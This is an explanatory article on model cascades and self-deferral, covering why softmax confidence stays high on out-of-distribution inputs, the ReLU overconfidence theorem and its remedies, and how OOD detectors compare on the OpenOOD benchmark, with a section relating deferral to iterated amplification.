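# Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a cheap model can know when to defer

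## Deferral, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A model cascade saves computation by running a small machine-learning model first and calling a stronger model only for the inputs that need it. If the small model's confidence in its answer is high enough, the cascade keeps that answer. Otherwise it defers, passing the input to the stronger model, which may be a larger network or a human expert. In self-deferral, the trigger comes from the small model itself, either from its confidence or from the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer (its features, or hidden states). A router is a related device that chooses between the models by predicting which one will do well.

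Small models are often made by distillation, in which developers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a more capable "teacher". A cascade saves compute by running the small model on every input and the large model only on the inputs the small model defers. *Gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on tuning small models for cascades, gives the example of a small model that uses 20% of the large model's compute. If that model defers one input in ten, the cascade uses 30% of the compute needed to run the large model on everything, which is 20% for the small model and 10% for the deferred inputs. The small model can be fairly weak, as long as it defers the requests outside its scope.

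Neural networks often fail to meet that last condition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy speech yet is often "highly confident in its erroneous classifications". Several of the agenda's authors had seen this while training such systems. A cascade built on that recogniser would keep many of its worst transcripts instead of deferring.

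### The deferral rule

The simplest rule compares one number with a threshold. The number is the small model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, write the rule out for a chain of any length; for two models it comes to this:

*answer if max p(y | x) > t; otherwise call the stronger model*

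Here x is the input, y ranges over the possible answers and t is the threshold. The rule requires no retraining. The operator chooses t after training, and a higher t improves accuracy but requires more calls to the stronger model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also derive the best possible rule, given a cost c for each call to the stronger model:

*defer if P(stronger model is right | x) − P(small model is right | x) > c*

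This rule needs the true probabilities, which are never available, but it shows that a threshold on the small model's confidence leaves out the stronger model's chance of being right. The omission does no harm if the stronger model is equally reliable on every input, because ranking inputs by the small model's chance of being right then gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two models. But if some inputs have random labels, both models are at chance on them, and deferring them costs money without improving accuracy. Deferring an input that is new to both models can waste money in the same way.

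The two rules also differ because confidence is only an estimate of the small model's chance of being right, and this difference matters more for unfamiliar inputs. Jitkrittum and colleagues report that confidence-based deferral often works very well in practice, about as well as more elaborate schemes. They also list a shift between training and test data as one setting where it can fail, since estimates that are reasonable on the training distribution may be poor on another.

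### What softmax confidence compares

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each answer it knows. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets it out, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

The outputs are positive, add up to one, and keep the order of the scores.

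Take an invented classifier that knows apples, pears and plums. A photograph of an apple produces the scores 5, 2 and 1, and softmax turns them into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now someone photographs a tennis ball, and the scores are −5, −8 and −9. Every score has dropped by 10, so on the raw scale the evidence for each fruit is far weaker. The probabilities are still 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding a constant a to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(a), which cancels. Softmax keeps the differences between scores and discards their overall level. Stretching the differences, on the other hand, raises confidence: scores of 10, 4 and 2 give the apple 99.7%. (For a common class of networks there is a proof that confidence can keep growing in this way as an input moves away from the training data.)

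The 93.6% is a conditional probability. In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), the formula for softmax gives the probability of class i given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. To get the probability that the tennis ball is an apple, one would have to multiply by the probability that it is any of the three fruits, which an ordinary classifier does not compute. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the assumption that the input belongs to a known class the closed-world assumption. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), which predates most of the deep-learning work on the subject, cautioned that normalising scores presumes all classes are known, and pointed out that the probabilities change whenever someone adds a class.

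Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate two kinds of uncertainty that low confidence can reflect: label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known answer applies, and OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the familiar distribution at all. A fruit halfway between a pear and an apple has high label uncertainty but no OOD uncertainty, and a confidence threshold defers it. The tennis ball is the reverse case, and the threshold lets it through. Confidence can still be a useful sign of novelty, and Li and colleagues describe it as highly competitive with more complicated detectors on standard benchmarks. But it works only when the two kinds of uncertainty are correlated, which the softmax formula doesn't guarantee.

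### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no precise definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting OOD inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference's. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, and a sentence unrelated to films is OOD for a model that rates how positive a film review is. An odd-looking animal from a low-probability region of the training distribution is an outlier but still in-distribution, because rarity alone does not make an input OOD.

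Researchers divide distribution shift into covariate shift, where inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, and semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes the model has never seen. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples of both from driving. A vision system faces semantic shift when a bicycle appears in its input for the first time. It faces covariate shift when it runs at night after operating only in daylight, where the categories of object are the same but performance is probably worse.

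New classes and covariate shift call for different behaviour. When the class is new, no answer on the small model's list can be right, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction. Under covariate shift, the right answer is on the list and the small model may well choose it, so deferring every such input would waste compute whenever the small model was right. Zhang and colleagues even count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a blurry dog is still a dog, while the broader definition counts both kinds of input as OOD. Under either definition, a cascade needs to defer the blurry dog only if the small model would get it wrong.

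Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs plainly do not. Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, as one of their familiar datasets. Photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, are then near OOD, while digits, textures and scenery are far OOD. The 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection were too varied to separate near from far by meaning, so they separated them by how well existing detectors did. Detectors therefore do worse on the near OOD inputs in that benchmark because of how those inputs were chosen, so the result is not an independent finding.

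### Measuring whether a signal works

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold. Softmax confidence can serve as the score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair made up of one member from each of two groups. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes it as the probability that a familiar example scores higher than an OOD one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have 0.7 and 0.4. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different test with a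 different result.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a more recent survey, describes FPR@95 as the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. Comparing papers takes some care, because Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

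Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. This holds on average over some set of inputs, so a calibrated model can still be badly wrong about a small part of the set.

### Ten thousand inputs

A hypothetical example shows how small that part can be. A cascade receives 10,000 inputs, of which 9,900 are familiar and 100 belong to classes the small model has never seen. The operator sets the threshold so the small model answers 95% of the familiar inputs. At that threshold, the signal fails to flag 60% of the novel inputs (an FPR@95 of 60%).

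| | Familiar | Novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the small model | 9,405 | 60 | 9,465 |
| Deferred to the stronger model | 495 | 40 | 535 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the small model's price is 20% of the large one's, the cascade costs about a quarter as much as running the large model on every input. Its 535 deferrals include 40 novel inputs, whereas deferring the same number at random would catch only about five. But the small model still answers the other 60 novel inputs confidently, and 495 of the deferrals are inputs of a familiar kind.

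This barely affects overall accuracy. Suppose the small model errs on 2% of the familiar inputs it answers, about 188 of them, and the stronger model gets everything right. Adding the 60 errors on novel inputs gives 248 errors, an accuracy of 97.5%. Accuracy would have been 98.1% with a perfect novelty signal and 97.1% with one that missed all 100 novel inputs. That is a difference of one percentage point, although accuracy on the novel inputs falls from 100% to zero.

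Calibration doesn't reveal the failure either. The small model's accuracy on its 9,465 answers is 97.4%, so if its confidence averages 98%, most people would call it well calibrated. Spot checks wouldn't help much, because a random sample of 100 of those answers has a better than even chance of containing no novel inputs. A test set that developers hold out from the training data contains none by construction. Someone will find the failure only by collecting novel inputs on purpose and scoring them separately.

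How much the 60 errors matter depends on the application. Mislabelling 60 holiday photographs is acceptable if it saves three quarters of the compute. But if the novel inputs are cases of an unfamiliar disease or a new kind of network attack, handling them may be the main reason to keep a stronger model.

### The same problem in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, came to this question through iterated amplification, a proposal for training models on tasks too hard for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions and gives them to copies of the current model. Together they form a slower but more capable system, and the model then learns to predict that system's answers in one pass.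 The cycle repeats with the improved model. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the second half of the cycle as distillation, in which a fast student model learns to reproduce the results of a system that needs far more time and resources to run.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, expect the student's errors to be larger on inputs off the training distribution. They suggest that the student answer when its confidence is high and fall back on the slow process when it is low, which amounts to self-deferral. They left this proposal for others to test, and it depends on the student's confidence being calibrated.

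In 2018 Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that the scheme was doomed. One critic described it as a chain of deferrals, in which each generation of the model passes questions it cannot answer to the previous one, down to the human. Every generation would then have to recognise questions outside its training, including ones that cannot be sampled in advance because only later, more capable generations will raise them. Misses would also add up. If each of ten links independently fails to defer on 1% of the questions it should pass down, the chance of at least one miss is close to 10%.

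Christiano answered that the scheme works somewhat differently. It mainly handles an unfamiliar question by repeatedly breaking it into simpler pieces until the pieces are familiar, rather than by passing it to a weaker but more robust agent. The earlier generation also generally takes no more compute to run than the later one. He agreed with the critic that the distribution of questions shifts as amplification goes on, and that the scheme needs a guarantee on inputs nobody can sample yet. He thought getting that guarantee would be pretty hard, though easier than solving the alignment problem as a whole.

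Breaking questions up gives the system a better way to handle unfamiliar inputs, but it still has to recognise them unless it breaks up every question. In that case, the fast student saves nothing in deployment. A student that answers some questions directly needs a signal for when to defer, just as the small model in a cascade does. Its confidence is computed from the same features as its answer, so if the network represents an unfamiliar input as though it were familiar, both are liable to be wrong. Proof and experiment are needed to establish how often the deferral signal fails on the inputs where deferral matters most.

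## Why a ReLU network grows more confident far from its training data

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early demonstration of confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, using images made by artificial evolution. The process started with random images, mutated them, and kept the image that a trained classifier scored highest for each class. Fewer than 50 rounds produced static that a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well against a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though for 45 of the 1,000 classes the process found an image that scored above 99%. Images built from repeating patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. People could not tell what most of the images were supposed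 to show, although many contained some fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class and evolved new ones. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, the evolutionary search still found images that were classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. Their leading explanation was that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so each class gets a much larger region than its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of those examples. This was a hypothesis, and the images came from a search for high confidence, so it remained unclear how confident a network is on distant inputs that nobody has optimised.

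### The theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common class of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as you like. Inputs that produce high confidence far from the training data can therefore be found without a search.

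A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant (an affine function). There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a single affine function on each. This is also true of networks with convolutions, skip connections or max pooling.

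Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is

*zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ*

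where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ are fixed for that region. Every score is now a straight line in α. One class has the steepest slope, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α, without limit. Softmax depends only on these leads:

*confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over each other class))*

As α grows, every term in the sum goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1.

The proof requires one class to have a steeper slope than all the others. Ties occur only in a negligible set of directions, unless two classes have identical weights in the region, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce that. The theorem also covers only the limit, so confidence may well dip as an input moves away from the data, and the proof doesn't establish how far out the rise begins.

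Suppose a network sorts a single input x into one of two classes, the gap between its class scores is 0.5x, and its training inputs run from −4 to 4. At x = 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At x = 4, the edge of the training data, the confidence is 88%. At x = 20, five times as far from zero as any training input, the gap is 10 and the confidence is over 99.99%. Any confidence threshold that lets a small model answer even its most confident training input will also let it answer x = 20.

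Temperature rescaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the confidence drops to 73% at x = 20 and to 52% at x = 2, but at x = 200 it is still above 99.99%. With two classes, rescaling leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so an operator who re-tunes the threshold defers the same inputs as before. A reject option, which lets the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, doesn't help either, because its confidence is high far from the training data.

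Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, which seems slightly too strong. The usual deferral rule sets only a lower limit on the score gap. A rule that also deferred whenever the gap exceeded the largest one seen in training would catch x = 20.

### A network that does the opposite

The same paper proves a contrasting result for radial basis function (RBF) networks. In these, each class score is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point:

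*zₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)*

A bump fades quickly with distance. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, and so is every score. The differences between scores are then also close to zero, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K. With ten classes, the confidence approaches 10%, which is low enough that a model with a confidence threshold defers.

The theorem gives an explicit distance. If γ = 1 and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total, then all ten probabilities lie within one percentage point of 10% at any point more than about 2.2 units from the nearest training example. So high confidence far from the data is a property of particular architectures. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

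### What happens with images

Hein and colleagues also trained a standard image network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, a subject it had never seen. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, so ordinary novel pictures are far from the theorem's limit, but the drop was too small to be of much use. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

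To test the theorem, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network reached 99.9% confidence. Every image reached that level, with a median factor of 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST digits.

The basic version of their proposed remedy fills half of every training batch with noise images and penalises confidence in any class on them. The stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there. The table gives mean confidence for CIFAR-10 networks under ordinary training and both versions of the remedy.

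| Images | Standard training | With noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET lowers confidence on noise to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy. It also generalises somewhat, lowering confidence on house numbers even though the training data contained none. But it makes no difference on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other kinds of object. A network can map a new object onto the features of a class it was trained on, and training on noise does not prevent that. A cascade using the ACET model would defer noise and most house numbers, but it would still answer about 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs at the threshold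 that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The theorem also applies to ACET. With ACET, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, which is further away but still finite.

### Which inputs can grow without limit

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so a noise image multiplied by eight is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to images, but the mechanism can still matter within the permitted range. When they forced the scaled noise back between 0 and 1, the standard CIFAR-10 network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. This finding is experimental rather than proven, and it covers only one kind of image.

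Other inputs, such as time, have no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to the case where only some of the inputs grow. Because the fixed inputs contribute only a constant to the first layer, the proof absorbs them into that layer's biases, leaving a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow. A model that takes a brain scan and a date as inputs will therefore become arbitrarily confident as the date advances, even if the scan looks normal.

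The paper tests this on networks trained with patient data from 2006 to 2008. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 on held-out data from those years, 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on the most recent data, which runs to 2025. The mechanism in the theorem does not account for all of this increase. The network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the disease stages, fell from about 49% to 6%, so the gap would have widened considerably even if confidence had not changed. This is close to the worst case for deferral, because the model is wrong far more often and its confidence does not fall to match.

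### Architectures with a guarantee

Bayesian methods can reduce this overconfidence by replacing fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and averaging the predictions. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), doing this for the last layer is enough. Far from the data, the score gap still grows in proportion to distance, but so does the uncertainty about it, so their ratio levels off. In the Alzheimer's experiment, this cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.52 to 0.38 and from 0.55 to 0.34. But the guarantee is fairly weak. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that, with two classes, confidence converges to a constant below 1 that need not be 50%. If the constant is 95% and the cascade's threshold is 90%, the small model still answers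 instead of deferring.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, get confidence all the way down to uniform. They add two density models, each a mixture of Gaussian bell curves. One estimates how common an input is among familiar data, and the other how common it is in a broad collection of unrelated images. The final prediction is a weighted average:

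*p(y | x) = p(familiar | x) · softmax(y | x) + p(unfamiliar | x) · 1/K*

An ordinary softmax lacks the weight p(familiar | x). Training keeps every bell curve for unrelated images wider than every curve for familiar ones. Far from the data, the narrower curves become negligible relative to the wider ones, so p(familiar | x) tends to 0 and each class's probability tends to 1/K, however confident the underlying ReLU network is.

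The method lost little accuracy, with a CIFAR-10 error of 5.8% against 5.6% for the standard network. Meinke and Hein then searched for high-confidence images in regions around noise images where their theorem guarantees low confidence. They found them every time for the standard network and for outlier exposure, which trains a network to have low confidence on miscellaneous images, but never for their own model. This test favours their model by construction. On CIFAR-100 photographs, where it has no such advantage, its AUROC was 0.942, slightly below the 0.953 of outlier exposure. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later acknowledged in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) that Gaussian mixtures are too weak for complex images to give any guarantee close to the training data. They replaced the mixtures with a network trained separately to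 distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This version keeps the guarantee far from the training data and adds one for small alterations of a given unfamiliar image.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler construction in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They add an extra class, meaning "none of these", and compute its score from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. The extra score grows quadratically with distance while the ordinary scores grow linearly, so it eventually exceeds them. In the two-class example, let the scores be 0.5x and 0, and give the extra class a score of 0.05x² − 4. At x = 2 the extra class gets less than 1% of the probability. At x = 20 the scores are 10, 0 and 16, and it gets 99.8%. A "none" class with an ordinary linear score has no such guarantee,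 because another class's score may grow faster.

Rashid and colleagues tested their networks on noise multiplied by 10,000. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a standard CIFAR-10 network and one trained with outlier exposure both accepted all of the noise, while theirs accepted none. On six more realistic sets of unfamiliar images, the standard network accepted an average of 51.1% and theirs accepted 6.0%. However, a network with an ordinary "none" class, trained on the same miscellaneous images, accepted 5.7%. The squared features therefore fix the overconfidence far from the training data, but most of the gain on realistic images seems to come from the extra training data.

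### Transformers and layer normalisation

The theorem doesn't apply directly to small language models, which are usually transformers. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's features to a standard size, so the network is no longer piecewise affine. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation keeps the scores bounded, which rules out confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales by statistics fixed during training, doesn't bound the scores.

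Normalisation can bound a network's raw output. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks that predict a number. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit away from the data for some training sets. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network prevents this. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) studies transformers as built in practice, where each layer adds its result to a running total. Normalising inside the layers does not bound that total, but also normalising the total before the final readout bounds the output.

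A network can still be very confident when its scores are bounded. Layer normalisation limits the length of a vector of 768 features to about 28, before any learned rescaling. If the weights for two answers differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their scores can reach about 28, which gives the lower-scoring answer a probability of less than one in a trillion. That confidence is far above any threshold an operator would choose.

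A network with bounded outputs can still make poor predictions. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples, with coefficients between −1 and 1. When they widened the range of the coefficients at test time, the predictions levelled off at fixed values regardless of the examples. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from about 0.00001 to 27 when the range was ten times wider. Removing the final normalisation and retraining removed the bound, but the errors still grew sharply. These models output numbers without confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deferral signal would have been triggered.

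Some evidence from the GPT-2 language models suggests that layer normalisation helps to regulate a model's confidence as well as bounding it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), versions with layer normalisation removed were markedly more overconfident than the originals, and the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from at most 0.02 to 0.034. The paper attributes this to a few neurons in the last block that normally use layer normalisation to adjust confidence across all possible next tokens at once. However, neither effect of layer normalisation guarantees that confidence will fall when a question is new.

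## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they score on benchmarks

A small model whose confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs needs another signal to trigger deferral. Researchers have proposed dozens of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors since 2016. Most of them leave the trained network unchanged and compute a new score from its outputs or features. In a cascade, the detector runs on every input, so it has to be accurate without using much compute.

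### Scores computed from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline in 2016 with maximum softmax probability (MSP), which scores an input by the classifier's softmax confidence, max p(y | x). A low score suggests that the input is novel. MSP needs no extra computation because the classifier already produces this value.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to this baseline and called the result ODIN. It divides the class scores by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000, and it nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence:

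*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log confidence(x))*

The nudge tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. At a temperature of 1, softmax confidence depends mostly on how far the top score is above that of the closest competing class. At a very high temperature, it ranks inputs by how far the top score is above the average score. At either temperature, softmax confidence ignores the overall level of the scores.

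ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. But the nudge requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass. If each pass takes about the same compute, ODIN triples the compute needed to run the small model. A cascade whose small model normally uses 20% of the large model's compute and defers one input in ten would then use 70% of the compute needed to run the large model on every input, up from 30%.

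Two other scores restore the overall level that softmax discards:

*max logit = max zₖ*

*energy = −log Σ exp(zₖ)*

Energy is low when at least one class score is high. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), familiar inputs often have lower energy than OOD ones after suitable training or calibration. The fruit classifier described earlier gave 93.6% confidence to both the apple, with class scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the tennis ball, with scores of −5, −8 and −9. Their energies are −5.07 and 4.93, so an energy threshold can separate them. Confidence and energy both take almost no computation.

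Detectors based on the size of the class scores help only if those scores fall on unfamiliar inputs, but a ReLU network's scores may rise far from the training data. For example, suppose a two-class network has scores of 0.5x and 0, and its training inputs run from −4 to 4. Its energy is −2.1 at x = 4 and −10 at x = 20. Lower energy is meant to indicate a more familiar input, so the detector rates x = 20 as more familiar than anything in the training set.

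### Distances between features

Other detectors compare an input's features with those of the training data. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why the features might contain information that confidence does not. Near any given input, confidence changes along only one direction in feature space. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 768 features, small movements in the other 767 directions leave confidence unchanged.

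The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average:

*distance = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)*

Here h is the input's feature vector, usually taken from the layer just before the class scores, and μₖ is the average feature vector for class k. Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how familiar features spread around their class averages. A shift of a given size adds more to the distance in directions where familiar features vary little. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, moving 5 units adds 25 to the distance in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole. Mahalanobis++, from 2025, first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

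The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It uses the distance to the k-th closest training example:

*distance = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖*

This takes far more memory than the Mahalanobis detector, which stores only the class averages and one matrix, about 5 megabytes in total. Storing 768 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 3.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number, roughly ten times the size of ViT-B/16.

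ViM is a hybrid of the two approaches. It removes the main directions of variation in the training features and measures the length of what remains, r. It then treats that length as the score of an extra class:

*p(unfamiliar | x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ exp(zₖ))*

The constant α, fitted on training data, puts the length on the same scale as the class scores. The result is high when the features contain a large component that familiar data rarely has, or when all the class scores are low. It works like the "none of these" class that Rashid and colleagues built, but needs no retraining and adds only a small matrix multiplication.

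A classifier can be confident about an input that lies far from its training data. Suppose the fruit classifier computes four features: the scores for apple, pear and plum, and a measure of gloss that doesn't affect those scores. Training apples have features near (5, 2, 1, 0), and familiar fruit rarely lies more than 1 unit from its nearest neighbour. A red glass bauble has features (5, 2, 1, 6). The classifier's confidence is 93.6%, so with a 90% threshold it labels the bauble an apple. A distance detector flags the bauble because it is about 6 units from the nearest training apple.

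A fruit halfway between an apple and a pear has features (3.5, 3.5, 1, 0). The classifier's confidence is 48%, so the confidence threshold defers the fruit. If the training set contains a similar fruit half a unit away, the distance detector accepts it, although the classifier is close to guessing.

### Training the network to signal novelty

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. Developers collect miscellaneous inputs that belong to none of the classes and add a second term to the loss:

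*loss = −log p(y | x) − (λ/K) Σ log p(k | x′)*

Here x is a familiar input with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K on the outlier. The noise training described earlier works on the same principle. Outlier exposure adds no computation at run time, since the operator can keep using confidence as the score.

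DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a second output c, between 0 and 1, for the network's confidence in its own answer. During training, the prediction p becomes c·p + (1 − c)·y, which mixes in more of the correct answer y when c is lower. The loss includes a penalty of −log c, which grows as c falls, so a low c reduces the total loss only on inputs the network would otherwise get wrong. Computing c takes little extra computation when the network runs. The network learns c from its errors on familiar inputs, so using c to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that they resemble the familiar ones it gets wrong.

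### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under common rules in OpenOOD v1.5. They trained small networks three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, and used public networks for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The researchers tuned methods with adjustable settings on separate validation images, whose categories do not appear in the test sets.

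The table gives AUROC for the methods described above and for ASH, which prunes the features before computing an energy score. The CIFAR-10 model is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet model is a ResNet-50, both standard convolutional networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
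| Max logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH has the best score in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also does much worse on transformers than on a ResNet. A developer therefore has to test a detector on the particular small model before choosing it. In the ImageNet tests, several methods improve a lot on plain confidence for far-OOD images, but the best gain for near-OOD images is about two points. Training with more varied image distortions raised ASH's near-OOD score further, from 0.782 to 0.822.

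Two later papers on the same benchmark also report FPR@95. Their AUROC figures match those of Zhang and colleagues, so their FPR@95 is presumably also the share of familiar inputs flagged, rather than the share of OOD inputs accepted. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives 65.7% for MSP on ImageNet's near OOD images. At that rate, a cascade would defer about two thirds of its ordinary traffic and lose most of its savings. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, *AOE* (2026) reports 19.8% on near OOD images and 13.1% on far ones, which would let a cascade keep much more of its savings.

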